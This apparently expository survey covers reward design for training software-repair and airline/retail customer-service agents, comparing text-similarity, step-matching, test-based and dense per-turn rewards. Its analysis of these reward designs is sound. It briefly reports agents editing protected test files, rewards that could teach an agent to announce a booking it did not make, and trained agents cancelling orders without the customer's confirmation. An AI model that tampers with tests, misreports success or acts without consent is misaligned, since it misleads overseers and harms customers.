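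## Software repair: resemblance to an expert's work versus passing tests

Software projects usually come with tests, so an agent that repairs code can get its reward from a program instead of a judge. The agent receives a bug report and a copy of the project. It runs commands to find the fault, edits files and submits its changes, called a patch. A program then runs the tests on the patched code.

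Most of the results below are for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from popular Python projects. *SERA* (2026) defines a task as solved if the patch makes the failing tests pass without breaking any that already passed. *Li²SAO* (2026) describes how to turn this rule into a reward. The trainer resets the project in a fresh container (an isolated computing environment), applies the patch, restores the protected test files in case the agent has changed them, and runs the tests. The reward is 1 if every required test passes and 0 otherwise.

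Rewarding a model for passing tests requires a working copy of every project, with the right libraries installed, in which to run each attempt. In early 2025 such copies were scarce, while GitHub, the code-sharing site, held millions of patches written by human developers. Some researchers therefore rewarded a model for writing patches that resembled an expert's, and ran no tests during training.

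### Scoring a patch by its resemblance to the developers' patch

*SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025), a project at Meta, filtered GitHub's history down to about 11 million code changes and chose training examples that fixed a reported bug. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model received the bug report and the full text of the relevant files, reasoned, and then wrote all its edits in one response. A response in the wrong format earned −1. Any other response earned a score between 0 and 1 for its textual similarity to the original fix, measured by a standard Python routine, so this is action matching with the whole set of edits treated as a single action.

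Suppose a shop accepts returns up to and including day 30, but its program refuses them on day 30. The program sets `limit = 30` and runs `return days < limit`. The developers fix the comparison. Another programmer could raise the limit to 31, which works equally well if days are whole numbers and nothing else uses the limit.

| New line | Works | Matching characters | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
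| `return days <= limit` (the developers' fix) | Yes | 20 | 1.00 |
| `return days >= limit` | No | 19 | 0.95 |
| `limit = 31` | Yes | 5 | 0.33 |

The similarity is twice the number of matching characters divided by the total length of the two texts. The second line differs from the developers' fix by one character, which makes the shop refuse nearly every valid return and accept the late ones. If these three patches form one group under GRPO, the wrong one gets an advantage of +0.62 and the working alternative gets −1.41. A real patch also contains file names and surrounding code, so actual scores would differ, but the similarity still would not measure what the code does. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may keep the model from exploring equivalent fixes.

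The trained model nevertheless solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a record for models under 100 billion parameters. To reach that figure, the system wrote 500 patches for each bug and used tests, including some the model had written, to choose which patch to submit. With 20 patches per bug, it solved 33.6%.

A simpler comparison gave each model the files that needed editing and let it write one patch:

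| Model | Correct format | Bugs fixed | Fixed, as a share of correctly formatted patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.2% | 5.4% | 44% |
| Fine-tuned | 96.2% | 29.6% | 31% |
| Similarity reward | 95.6% | 34.8% | 36% |

The jump from 5.4% to 34.8% mostly reflects learning the format. When the untrained model wrote a readable patch, the patch was correct 44% of the time, though perhaps on easier bugs. The comparison with fine-tuning is more informative because both models could write the format and learned from the same set of code changes. The model trained with the similarity reward fixed 26 more of the 500 bugs than the fine-tuned model, a difference of 5.2 percentage points.

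Wei and colleagues also trained a version that earned a reward only for reproducing the developers' patch exactly. Its average reward was still close to zero when training ended, and it repaired fewer bugs than the version with partial credit. A patch can be written in so many ways that rewards for exact matches are as sparse as the outcome rewards they were meant to replace.

A model can compare a generated patch with the developers' patch by meaning, so that different wording isn't penalized. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA's researchers asked Kimi-Dev-72B, a model specialized in software, whether the two patches were equivalent and used the probability of "yes" as the reward. The table shows the share of bugs that a 14-billion-parameter model fixed, averaged over four runs.

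| Reward | Right files given | Files found by a search step |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 41.7% | 38.8% |
| Similarity of text | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| Similarity of text, scores below 0.5 set to 0 | 42.8% | 41.6% |
| Similarity of meaning | 43.0% | 42.3% |

Comparing meaning was better than comparing text by 0.4 points in one setting and 1.1 in the other, or about two and five bugs. If penalizing equivalent fixes did great damage, a judge that recognizes them should have brought a larger gain. But the judge also relies on the developers' patch, and it may fail to recognize a fix as different as `limit = 31`. The researchers conclude from the third row that text similarity below 0.5 is an unreliable guide. This fits the shop example, where the working alternative scored 0.33.

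### Supervised Reinforcement Learning: matching one command at a time

Comparing only finished patches gives no guidance on how to search a project or investigate a fault. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Hsu and colleagues, mostly at Google, 2025) moved the comparison to the individual steps of an expert's run. The method splits a successful run by the expert, a stronger model, into steps and makes each step a separate training example. In software, a step's action is the command the environment carries out, such as listing files or opening one. In the paper's software experiment, the model being trained receives the expert's two most recent commands and their outputs, writes its own reasoning, and proposes the next command.

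Only the command affects the score, which comes from the same Python routine as in *SWE-RL*:

R = 2M / T

T is the combined length of the two commands. To calculate M, the routine finds the longest stretch of text the commands share, looks for further matches to the left and right of it, and adds up the lengths of all the matches. A response in the wrong format earns −1.

Suppose the expert's next command is `cat orders.py` (13 characters), which prints a file. The model proposes `less orders.py` (14 characters), which shows the same file in a different viewer. The only match is the file name with the space before it, 10 characters, so the score is 2 × 10 / 27, or 0.74. If the model instead writes `cat order.py`, leaving out one letter, the matches are `cat order` (9 characters) and `.py` (3 characters). The score is then 2 × 12 / 25, or 0.96, even though the command fails because the file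 doesn't exist. An agent that sensibly began by running the tests, with `pytest tests/`, would score below 1/3.

As with the matching rewards for phone agents, the model can use its own reasoning to reach the expert's command. Deng and colleagues also discard uninformative examples, on which all the model's attempts get nearly the same score. Training is still offline, so the model doesn't practice recovering from the missing file.

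Training for software repair started from a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder and used 5,000 runs that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had completed successfully. Splitting these runs gave 134,000 training steps, about 27 per run.

| Model | Right files given | End to end |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.8% | 3.2% |
| SWE-Gym-7B, fine-tuned on recordings | 8.4% | 4.2% |
| Step matching | 14.8% | 8.6% |

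In the end-to-end test, where the system also had to find the files, the model trained with step matching solved about 43 of the 500 tasks, compared with 21 for the fine-tuned model. Deng and colleagues call this a direct and fair comparison of the two methods because both models started from the same base model.

The training data differed, however. SWE-Gym's recordings come from older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the 5,000 runs come from a later project called SWE-smith. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) lists two 32-billion-parameter models that started from the same version of Qwen2.5-Coder and learned by ordinary fine-tuning. The one trained on SWE-Gym's recordings solved 20.6% of SWE-bench Verified, and the one trained on SWE-smith's solved 40.2%. Better recordings alone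 might therefore double a model's score, which is about the gain that Deng and colleagues attribute to their method. To separate the effect of the method from that of the data, they would have to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter model on the same 5,000 runs.

The researchers also didn't train a software agent on test results, which they considered too slow and unstable, so the experiment can't show which reward is better. The model practiced issuing commands but was evaluated on how well it writes a patch within a fixed sequence of stages. The result is some evidence that matching commands teaches a model about repairing code, but it doesn't show whether the model can sustain a repair over dozens of its own commands.

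### Matching as a first stage: the mathematics experiment

Deng and colleagues made the missing comparison, but in mathematics. They trained a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 difficult problems with worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1. A step here is a numbered part of the solution, and the outcome reward depends on the final answer. The table gives the published average of seven scores on four sets of competition-level problems.

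| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the solutions | 16.3 |
| Outcome reward | 24.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then outcome reward | 17.4 |
| Matching the whole solution at once | 25.9 |
| Outcome reward, starting from partial solutions | 26.6 |
| Step matching | 27.6 |
| Step matching, then outcome reward | 28.3 |

The outcome reward alone achieved nothing, probably because the model rarely solved such hard problems. After step matching, the model was more likely to reach a correct answer, and the outcome reward could then reinforce correct solutions whether or not they resembled DeepSeek's. UI-Venus-1.5 also used step matching before the outcome reward for phone agents. Not all imitation prepares a model for the outcome reward, since fine-tuning followed by that reward left the model worse than it began.

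The differences are smaller than they appear in the table. The seven scores listed for step matching average 26.9, not the published 27.6. Three of the seven also come from tests of only 30 or 40 questions, each answered once, so one question changes the score by 3.3 or 2.5 points. Without those three, the averages are 26.1 for the outcome reward, 27.1 for step matching and 27.6 for the two in sequence. The order stays the same, but the half-point gain over step matching alone is weak evidence that the second stage helps. A smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, also scored higher with both stages (19.5) than with the outcome reward alone (17.7) or no training (16.4).

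In R³, shown in the sixth row of the table, the model starts near the end of a recorded expert solution and has to finish it, and later starts from earlier and earlier points. It is rewarded only for the right answer. Starting from the expert's partial solutions makes success more frequent, and the model isn't penalized for finishing differently. R³'s score of 26.6 is within 0.3 points of the recalculated average for step matching. Much of the benefit of having recordings may therefore be available without rewarding resemblance to them.

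Step matching also depended on discarding uninformative examples. Without that filter, it averaged 24.7, about the same as no training. The outcome-reward run used a similar filter, so the comparison is fair in this respect. But the second stage added training, and Deng and colleagues didn't train with either reward alone for the same total amount or try the two stages in reverse order.

### Training on test results

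Golubev and colleagues, mostly at Nebius, showed that a software agent can learn from test results over long, interactive runs. They trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on 7,249 tasks with working copies of the projects. The agent could run any shell command, edit files and decide when to submit.

The untrained model solved only 11.4% of SWE-bench Verified, mainly because it often wrote commands in the wrong format. To get it started, the researchers ran it ten times on every training task and fine-tuned it on the 6,548 runs that passed the tests, leaving out turns with formatting errors. This step trains the model to imitate its own successful runs, so it needs neither an expert nor a reference solution path.

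In the reinforcement-learning stage, the agent made ten attempts at each task. An attempt earned 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing, minus a penalty for running long:

penalty = (T − L) / (T_max − L), if T is at least L

Here T is the number of turns the agent took, L is the number of turns after which the penalty begins, and T_max is the most turns allowed. With L = 40 and T_max = 80, for example, a success in 60 turns earns 0.5, a success in 80 turns 0, and a failure in 80 turns −1. The penalty makes the reward slightly denser, because failed attempts of different lengths get different scores. But in a group with no successes, it can only train the agent to fail in fewer turns.

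The next table shows the share of tasks solved in one attempt, averaged over ten runs. The last two columns are for newer tasks from another benchmark, SWE-rebench, which were not in the training data.

| Training so far | SWE-bench Verified | May tasks | June tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| Fine-tuning on its own successes | 20.5% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| Test reward | 35.7% | 36.5% | 31.2% |
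| Test reward, with longer runs allowed | 39.0% | 35.0% | 31.7% |

The first stage of reinforcement learning added 15 points on SWE-bench Verified and 10 to 14 on the newer tasks. This is good evidence that a single reward at the end can train an agent over dozens of turns, once the agent succeeds often enough to earn that reward. The second stage brought no clear gain on the newer tasks. The final score of 39.0% is slightly below the 40.2% of the smaller model fine-tuned on SWE-smith's recordings. Imitating a strong expert therefore worked at least as well in absolute terms, but it requires access to such an expert.

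Failed attempts were useful too. Some trainers discard runs that exceed the model's maximum length because they consider the rewards noisy. Golubev and colleagues found that in many of these runs, the agent was repeating itself in a loop. Discarding those runs removed the penalty for looping, so the agent could loop more often. Recordings of successful experts rarely contain such loops.

Golubev and colleagues name credit assignment as a fundamental difficulty that remains. *BoostAPR* (2026) divided the credit among the edited lines of a patch and found that this helped, although most of the improvement came from rewarding the whole patch for its test results. Golubev and colleagues also observe that a pass-or-fail reward encourages an agent to submit a patch confidently even when it is unlikely to work, since under their formula an agent that gives up gets the same reward as one that submits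 a bad patch.

Even tests can reject a valid fix that differs from the developers'. The tests usually accompany the developers' patch and may call a new function by the name the developers gave it, so an agent that fixes the bug but picks another name fails. Golubev and colleagues removed tasks with signs of this problem before training. *CodeMidas* (2026) cites studies of overly strict tests and of tests that accept incorrect patches. Test rewards still depend somewhat on the developers' solution, though much less than text-similarity rewards do.

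### Partial credit for some of the tests

A denser reward is available without any comparison to an expert, because a project normally has many tests. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on SWE-Gym, a set of software tasks with working copies of the projects. They compared four rewards:

| Reward | Score after training |
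|---|---|
| No training | 4.0% |
| 1 for passing all the tests, otherwise 0 | 4.2% |
| Share of the tests passed | 22.0% |
| Tests written by CodeRM-8B, a small judge model | 7.2% |
| Tests written by GPT-4.1 | 9.3% |

Suppose a task has ten tests and four attempts pass 0, 3, 3 and 7 of them. A pass-or-fail reward gives all four a zero, so training on them doesn't change the model. Rewarding the share of tests passed gives them advantages of −1.31, −0.10, −0.10 and +1.51, and training moves the model toward the attempt that passed the most tests. Wang and Ammanabrolu conclude that this finer reward is essential for complex tasks.

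The result is weaker than the table suggests. The agents were trained on 90 tasks and tested on 25. The software score is described in the text as the share of tests passed, but the table labels it a success rate. With 25 tasks, a success rate from one run would have to be a multiple of 4%, and 4.2%, 7.2% and 9.3% are not. If the score is the share of tests passed, one of the agents was trained on exactly the quantity used to grade it. An agent could also score 22% on that measure without fully repairing any bug.

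The pass-or-fail reward probably failed more because the agent was weak at the start than because of the reward itself. When each attempt has a 4% chance of success, 85% of groups of four attempts contain no success. Golubev and colleagues used much the same reward, but with ten attempts per task and a model that already solved about a fifth of its test problems. Partial credit for passing some of the tests is therefore most useful for a weak agent. Fine-tuning the agent on its own successes first is another way to address the same problem.

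The two judges' low scores also leave open whether a model can usefully supplement the tests. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a model specifically to evaluate software agents' work. They point out that tests can't rank two successful attempts or two failed ones, whereas a model's scores can. An agent trained by reinforcement learning with their model's feedback solved three percentage points more of SWE-bench Verified than one trained with tests alone.

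### Recipes from 2026

As working copies of projects became easier to obtain, developers moved toward rewarding test results. *Kimi-Dev* (2025), whose model NVIDIA used as a judge, had already used tests instead of *SWE-RL*'s text similarity to reduce shortcuts and improve solutions. Its model solved 60.4% of SWE-bench Verified. NVIDIA's next version, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), added a stage in which the agent works through many turns in a running project and is rewarded according to test results. The trainers made 64 attempts at each task. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, all 64 fail only 27% of the time, compared with 85% for a group of eight. A survey, *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), recommends test results as the main reward wherever tests are available, with similarity only as a supplement.

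*SWE-Master* (2026) describes one of the strongest recipes of this kind for a mid-sized open model. The researchers collected runs from stronger models, fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder on the long runs, then used reinforcement learning with real test results. The agent solved 61.4% of SWE-bench Verified, and 70.8% when a language model helped choose among eight attempts.

It is less certain how much of that 61.4% is due to the test reward, because fine-tuning had also improved a great deal. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) lists three other 32-billion-parameter models, trained by fine-tuning alone, that solved 54.2%, 56.1% and 62.4%. The best of them matches *SWE-Master* without any reward for passing tests during training. The models differ in their data and tools, so the test reward may still have been necessary, but a high final score is not enough to show that the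 reward used in the last stage of training helped.

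## Airline customer service: extra reward for matching reference calls

Unlike a software agent, which starts with a complete bug report, a customer-service agent has to get the details of its task from a person, who may not mention everything at once. The airline part of *τ-bench* allows a close comparison of the two rewards because every task includes both a target database and the reference calls that produce it.

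### An airline task and its two possible rewards

*τ²-bench* prints the instructions for one simulated customer. She wants to fly from Chicago to Philadelphia on May 26, on the same flight as her May 10 trip, but she doesn't know the flight number. She would like to bring a second passenger, but will travel alone if the price is above $500. She will pay only with a single travel certificate. The language model that plays her is prompted to give details only as the agent asks for them.

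The agent never sees these instructions. It gets a written policy and 12 tools, six that read the airline's database of 2,000 reservations and six that change it. At each turn it either sends a message or calls a tool. The policy forbids some requests, such as changing a basic economy ticket, and requires the customer's explicit consent before any change to the database. In this task, the agent has to find the May 10 reservation, check the price for May 26, and make one booking.

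When the conversation ends, a program compares hashes (short fingerprints) of the database tables, according to *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy*. An agent that books two seats for $600 fails, while one that finds the flight number in an unusual way passes. In most tasks, the main reward doesn't also require the agent to make particular calls, according to *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026).

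A trainer can therefore score the same attempt with both an outcome reward from the final database and an action-matching reward from the reference calls, without extra labeling. Any mistake in the reference affects both rewards. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks lists 24 of the 50 as faulty, with wrong answer keys, ambiguous descriptions and contradictions of the policy. If the recorded answer breaks the policy, the outcome reward penalizes an agent for following the policy, and a matching reward penalizes it again.

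The simulated customer also makes mistakes. Reviewers who read 100 airline conversations for *τ²-bench* found customer errors in 47 and errors that made success impossible in 13. At that rate, even a faultless agent would fail about one attempt in eight.

### Training on the result alone

In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned Qwen3 models on about 2,000 synthetic conversations. They then trained the models with GRPO on the original benchmark's 50 airline and 115 retail tasks, using eight attempts per task and a pass-or-fail reward, while GPT-4o played the customer. They dropped the benchmark's requirement that the agent's messages contain certain information, because it kept the models from learning which tools to call.

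The table gives success rates on *τ²-bench*. In its telecom tasks, the agent talks a customer through repairs to a phone.

| Parameters and domain | Untrained | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, then outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, airline | 12.5% | 16.0% | 19.0% |
| 14 billion, airline | 14.8% | 24.0% | 38.0% |
| 32 billion, airline | 23.5% | 31.1% | 45.4% |
| 8 billion, telecom | 19.1% | 9.0% | 21.8% |
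| 14 billion, telecom | 29.9% | 23.5% | 33.4% |
| 32 billion, telecom | 24.8% | 19.3% | 28.3% |

The airline gains are probably inflated because the agents had trained on tasks similar to the test tasks. The airline domain of *τ²-bench* is a checked and revised version of the original, again with 50 tasks. (*Not Every User Says It All* (2026), a later study of the retail tasks, trains on 80 of them and evaluates on the other 34.) Telecom is a cleaner test because the reinforcement-learning stage included no telecom tasks. Imitation lowered all three models' telecom scores, and the outcome reward then raised them to about three points above their starting scores.

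Without the demonstrations, the outcome reward alone raised the 32-billion-parameter model's airline score from 23.5% to 41.0%. Zhao and colleagues argue that rewards for matching tool names and parameters discourage trial and error, but they didn't train a model with such a reward, so their results don't show whether it would have helped or hurt.

### Adding a reward at every turn

Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, tried adding an extra reward for matching reference calls. They trained two Qwen models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, on the original airline tasks, and tested them four times on each of the 50 airline tasks in *τ²-bench*. They first sorted every turn into a tier and gave each tier a reward value that seemed reasonable, then later revised two of the values.

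| Turn | First design | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of a reference call | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Right tool, some arguments right | 0.5 to 0.99 | 0.5 to 0.99 |
| Other lookup | 0.3 | 0 |
| Other change to the database | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Message to the customer | 0 | no change listed |
| Call that returns an error | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Repeated call | −0.2 | no change listed |

A call to the right tool with some matching arguments earns 0.5 plus half the share of reference arguments it matches. Under either design, cancelling order 4421 in the shop example would earn 0.75, and a booking that matches eight of the ten reference arguments but has the wrong passengers and payment would earn 0.9.

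To turn these rewards into updates, Modecrua and colleagues used a method called MT-GRPO. Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Credit Assignment*, introduced it for a task with only two turns, a Wikipedia search followed by an answer. Extended to longer conversations, the advantage at turn k is

Aₖ = (aₖ + aₖ₊₁ + … + a_last) + O

O is the ordinary GRPO advantage for the final result. Each a is calculated the same way from the group's rewards at a single turn. A turn gets credit only for its own reward and later ones.

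In the original two-turn experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way gave exactly the right answer 50.1% of the time, compared with 33.5% when Zeng and colleagues added the same rewards together and gave both turns the same advantage. With outcome rewards alone, the model stopped searching and scored zero.

### How a rewarded lookup ends up with a penalty

Modecrua and colleagues noticed that in long conversations, the last term could swamp the others. Suppose two of four attempts at a task succeed. Their convention seems to be to divide by three instead of four inside the standard deviation, which makes O about +0.87 for a success and −0.87 for a failure. A lookup with a reward of 0.3 is so common that it gains an advantage of only about +0.05 over the other attempts. If we leave out later turns, a lookup in a failed attempt then gets

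0.05 − 0.87 = −0.82

So training discourages the lookup even though the designers gave it a positive reward. Modecrua and colleagues call this "advantage misalignment" and treat it as a fundamental problem with dense rewards.

This penalty comes from the ordinary noise of an outcome reward rather than the dense reward. Under plain GRPO, the same lookup in a failed attempt would get −0.87, which is slightly worse. With the dense reward, a lookup in a successful attempt gets 0.05 + 0.87, or +0.92. If lookups are equally common in successes and failures, the ±0.87 terms cancel over many attempts and leave the intended +0.05.

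A more serious flaw in the first design comes from dividing by the standard deviation at each turn. Suppose that at turn five, three attempts look something up and earn 0.3 each, while the fourth asks the customer to confirm the booking, as the policy requires, and earns 0. Normalization gives each lookup +0.5 and the request for confirmation −1.5. If the fourth attempt succeeds, that adds 0.87, but the request still ends up at −0.63 because a 0.3 difference in reward, chosen by intuition, has outweighed the result of the whole conversation.

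Adding up many such terms makes this worse. If an attempt has 20 turns left and their advantages are independent and of typical size 1, their sum will typically be about 4.5, compared with an outcome advantage of about 1. Zeng and colleagues' task had at most one such term. The calibration sets the reward for lookups to zero, which removes the penalty in the confirmation example. This is a good reason for the change whether or not the argument about misalignment is right.

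They also changed the formula, to

Aₖ = N(rₖ + 0.9·rₖ₊₁ + 0.81·rₖ₊₂ + … + discounted final result) + 0.3·O

where r is the reward at each turn and N is the usual comparison with the group. A result 20 turns away counts for only 0.12 inside the brackets, which they expect to protect early lookups from the outcome. But N divides by the standard deviation again. If the attempts are equally long and differ only in their final result, N stretches the 0.12 back to full size, and an early lookup in a failed attempt gets −0.87 − 0.26, or −1.13. That is a larger penalty than before.

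### Common in successes is not the same as useful

To calibrate the rewards, Modecrua and colleagues collected 5,952 attempts and measured how strongly the presence of each tier correlated with success. Their rule is to make a tier's reward proportional to that correlation, or zero if it is weak, and then check that the resulting advantages have the intended sign. They repeated this two or three times.

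| Turn | Passing attempts | Failing attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of a reference call | 68.4% | 1.3% |
| Right tool, some arguments right | 54.2% | 45.8% |
| Other lookup | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Other change to the database | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| Call that returns an error | 12.0% | 88.0% |

Lookups are as common in failures as in successes, so they earn no reward under this rule. If every attempt opens the reservation, that step can't distinguish successes from failures, even though an agent can't change a reservation it hasn't found. The rule can also reward actions that don't contribute to success. A message telling the customer that the booking went through would mostly follow correct bookings, so rewarding it would teach the agent to announce success.

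Exact reference calls correlate with success almost by construction, because replaying them produces the target database. When a task needs only one change, making the reference call is nearly equivalent to passing the check. Rewarding that call then adds little to the outcome reward except that the reward comes earlier and at a more precise point, which could still help with credit assignment. In tasks with several changes, the extra reward also gives credit for getting some of them right.

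Pooling attempts from different tasks creates another problem. Suppose a hard task requires a search for connecting flights and an easy one doesn't. Across the two tasks, these searches will correlate with failure, even though the hard task requires them. GRPO compares only attempts at the same task, so the relevant correlation is the one within tasks. Even a correlation within tasks wouldn't prove that a turn contributed to the outcome. To establish that, a trainer would have to continue the same conversation many times with and without the turn and compare the results.

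The published figures also seem to mix two measures. The two percentages add up to about 100 for partly correct calls, lookups and errors, as they would if each row divided all such turns between passing and failing attempts, but they don't in the other rows. About 56% of the attempts passed, so a turn unrelated to success would split roughly 56 to 44. On that reading, partly correct calls, at 54.2 to 45.8, show no sign of helping, yet they kept a reward of at least 0.5. The final rewards also aren't proportional to the correlations. Errors and unlisted database changes both receive a penalty of 0.1, although errors are far more concentrated in failing attempts.

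### Did the dense reward do the harm?

The 30-billion-parameter model completed 58.0% of its test conversations before training, 68.0% after training with a sparse reward, 54.0% with the first dense design, and 69.5% after calibration. If the reward caused the fall from 68.0% to 54.0%, a developer who adds a seemingly sensible bonus for useful steps could end up with an agent that performs worse than it did before training.

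The complete set of runs supports this much less clearly. Learning rates, which set the size of each update, are in millionths.

| Model and reward | Learning rate | Steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30B, untrained | – | 0 | 58.0% |
| 30B, sparse, plain GRPO | not given | 480 | 54.0% |
| 30B, sparse, MT-GRPO | 3 | 60 | 68.0% |
| 30B, first dense design | 1 | 187 | 54.0% |
| 30B, dense design, new formula | not given | 251 | 56.5% |
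| 30B, calibrated | not given | not given | 69.5% |
| 4B, untrained | – | 0 | 63.8% |
| 4B, sparse, MT-GRPO | 2 | 60 | 64.6% |
| 4B, first dense design | 1.5 | 116 | 57.3% |
| 4B, calibrated | 0.5 | 180 | 59.1–66.7% |
| 4B, calibrated | 2 | 60 | 62.0% |
| 4B, calibrated, new argument comparison and prompt | 2 | 430 | 68.0% |

The second row is the strongest evidence against the claim, because a run with a sparse reward and no dense reward also ended at 54.0%. If the only reward is for the outcome, every a in the MT-GRPO formula is zero and the method reduces to plain GRPO, so the second and third rows should describe the same training signal. Yet their results differ by 14 points, the same gap that Modecrua and colleagues set out to explain with the dense reward.

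One possible explanation is the length of training. The successful sparse run stopped after 60 steps, and the paper reports that the 4-billion-parameter model declined significantly after step 70 with the same kind of reward. The other sparse run had eight times as many steps as the successful one, and the first dense run had three times as many. Another possibility is that the "sparse" MT-GRPO run gave some reward for reference calls. The paper reports that 86.4% of its effective updates went to turns that involved such calls. An outcome reward alone wouldn't do this, because it gives every turn in an attempt the same advantage.

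Modecrua and colleagues attribute 70% of the gap (9.8 percentage points) to the learning rate, which was three times as high in the sparse run. They attribute another 25% (3.5 points) to dense rewards spreading the updates over unimportant turns, and only 5% (0.7 points) to advantage misalignment, the problem that motivates the new formula. They describe no experiment behind this split, and establishing it would require one, such as running the dense design at the higher learning rate.

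Chance in testing could explain the smaller differences. With 200 independent test conversations and a success rate near 68%, the standard error would be about 3.3 points for one run and nearly 5 for the difference between two runs. The conversations aren't fully independent, because each task appears four times. A gap of 14 points is probably not due to chance in testing, but the 1.5 points that calibration added to the best sparse run amount to three conversations.

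Only one pair of runs used the same learning rate, drift penalty and number of steps, and in that pair the 4-billion-parameter model scored higher with the sparse reward (64.6%) than with the calibrated one (62.0%). The reported gain for this model, from 63.8% to 66.7%, uses the highest score in a range that starts at 59.1%, which is below the untrained score. The version that reached 68.0% trained seven times as long and used a new prompt.

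Several other figures don't fit the description of the test. Scores from 200 conversations should be multiples of half a percent, but most of the smaller model's scores aren't. The calibrated 30-billion-parameter model reportedly passed all four trials on 53.0% of tasks, which is impossible with 50 tasks. Another table gives the smaller model 69.3% at step 180 of the run whose best score is listed elsewhere as 66.7%. The paper also says the training and test tasks don't overlap, which is hard to reconcile with *τ²-bench*'s description of its airline domain as a revision of the original.

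The first dense design may still be a poor one. The confirmation example gives a reason to expect problems from it, and both models ended up below their untrained scores. But the evidence doesn't separate the design's effect from the effects of the learning rate and the length of training. It also doesn't show that a calibrated reward for reference calls works better than rewarding the result alone.

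### A model that judges each turn

In *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Interactive Multimodal Tool-Use Agents*, Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025) use the reference calls more loosely. GPT-4.1 reads them alongside the whole conversation and scores each turn. A correct turn gets 1. A turn with a minor slip, or one that goes wrong because of an earlier mistake, gets 0. A major error, such as cancelling the wrong order, gets −1, but only one turn per attempt can get this score. GPT-4.1 can accept a sensible lookup that isn't in the reference.

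The outcome reward in this experiment also relies on matching. A program compares the arguments of the agent's successful database-changing calls with those in the reference. It ignores lookups, so the two-call shortcut from the shop example would pass.

A success is worth 10 points, correct turns add up to 5 in total, and a major error costs 5. For attempts of ten turns, the totals work out like this:

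| Attempt | Total |
|---|---|
| Success with two minor slips | 10 + 4 = 14 |
| Failure, nine correct turns, then a major error | 4.5 − 5 = −0.5 |
| Failure, two correct turns, then a major error and its consequences | 1 − 5 = −4 |

An outcome reward alone would give the two failures the same score. Here the agent that got further scores higher, but no failure can score as high as a success, because failures earn at most 5 points and successes at least 10. The airline tiers did not guarantee that successes would outscore failures.

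Tan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 3,000 synthetic retail tasks and tested it on the 115 retail tasks of *τ-bench*. Some runs also included mathematics problems so that the model would keep checking its own reasoning.

| Training | Passed one attempt | Passed all four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 21.7% |
| GRPO, outcome reward | 51.3% | 27.0% |
| GRPO, outcome and judged turns | 53.9% | 30.4% |
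| GRPO, outcome, judged turns and mathematics | 57.4% | 33.9% |

The judged turns alone led to three more completed tasks out of 115. Combining them with mathematics added seven, although mathematics without the judge brought no clear gain over plain GRPO. For a voice model that trained on mathematics either way, the judge added six tasks when the customer typed and three when the customer spoke. Each difference is small, but all three favor the judge, and the comparisons are cleaner than those in the airline experiment.

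In the same paper, the GRPO agent became less reliable on airline tasks after training only on retail with the outcome reward. It passed all four attempts on 4% of airline tasks (two tasks), down from 20% (ten tasks) before training. Tan and colleagues also saw agents become overconfident and cancel orders without asking the customer to confirm. The paper doesn't report airline scores for the agents trained with the judge.

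They then tested whether it helps to give each score at the turn that earned it. They used PPO, an older algorithm that can give different parts of an attempt different rewards. When they applied one total to the whole attempt and also trained on the mathematics problems, the agent passed 53.0% of the retail tasks, compared with 48.7% for the outcome reward alone. When they attached each turn's score to the end of that turn, training became unstable and the reward fell below that of plain PPO.

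Zeng and colleagues had found the opposite, that assigning rewards to individual turns worked better than summing them. But their task had only two turns, and a program could check whether the search had worked. In a conversation of up to 30 turns, a judge can easily attribute an error to the wrong turn. If it marks the major error at turn 12 instead of turn 9, the total reward stays about the same, but turn-by-turn rewards penalize the wrong action.

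Tan and colleagues also tried using the reference calls during the conversation. When a judge detected that the agent was departing from them, it interrupted the agent and inserted a one-sentence warning that its reasoning might be wrong. This destabilized training, and the agent performed worse than the baseline. They attribute this to the disruption of the model's own reasoning.

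## Retail service and web search: dividing one final reward among many steps

In the airline and retail experiments, the extra guidance at each turn came from reference calls. Other methods estimate how much each turn contributed from the final result or the correct answer. If these methods work, an agent can get frequent guidance without losing credit when its calls differ from the reference calls.

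### Retail tasks: one reward, spread out or concentrated

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, tested the simplest version of this idea on retail tasks from *τ²-bench*. A typical task needs five to eight dependent calls. To exchange an item, for example, the agent has to find the customer, open the order, look up the replacement product and then make the exchange. Only the last call changes the database. In the successful attempts the researchers traced, 72 of the 76 identifiers in the final calls did not appear in the customer's instructions, so the agent could only have got them from earlier lookups.

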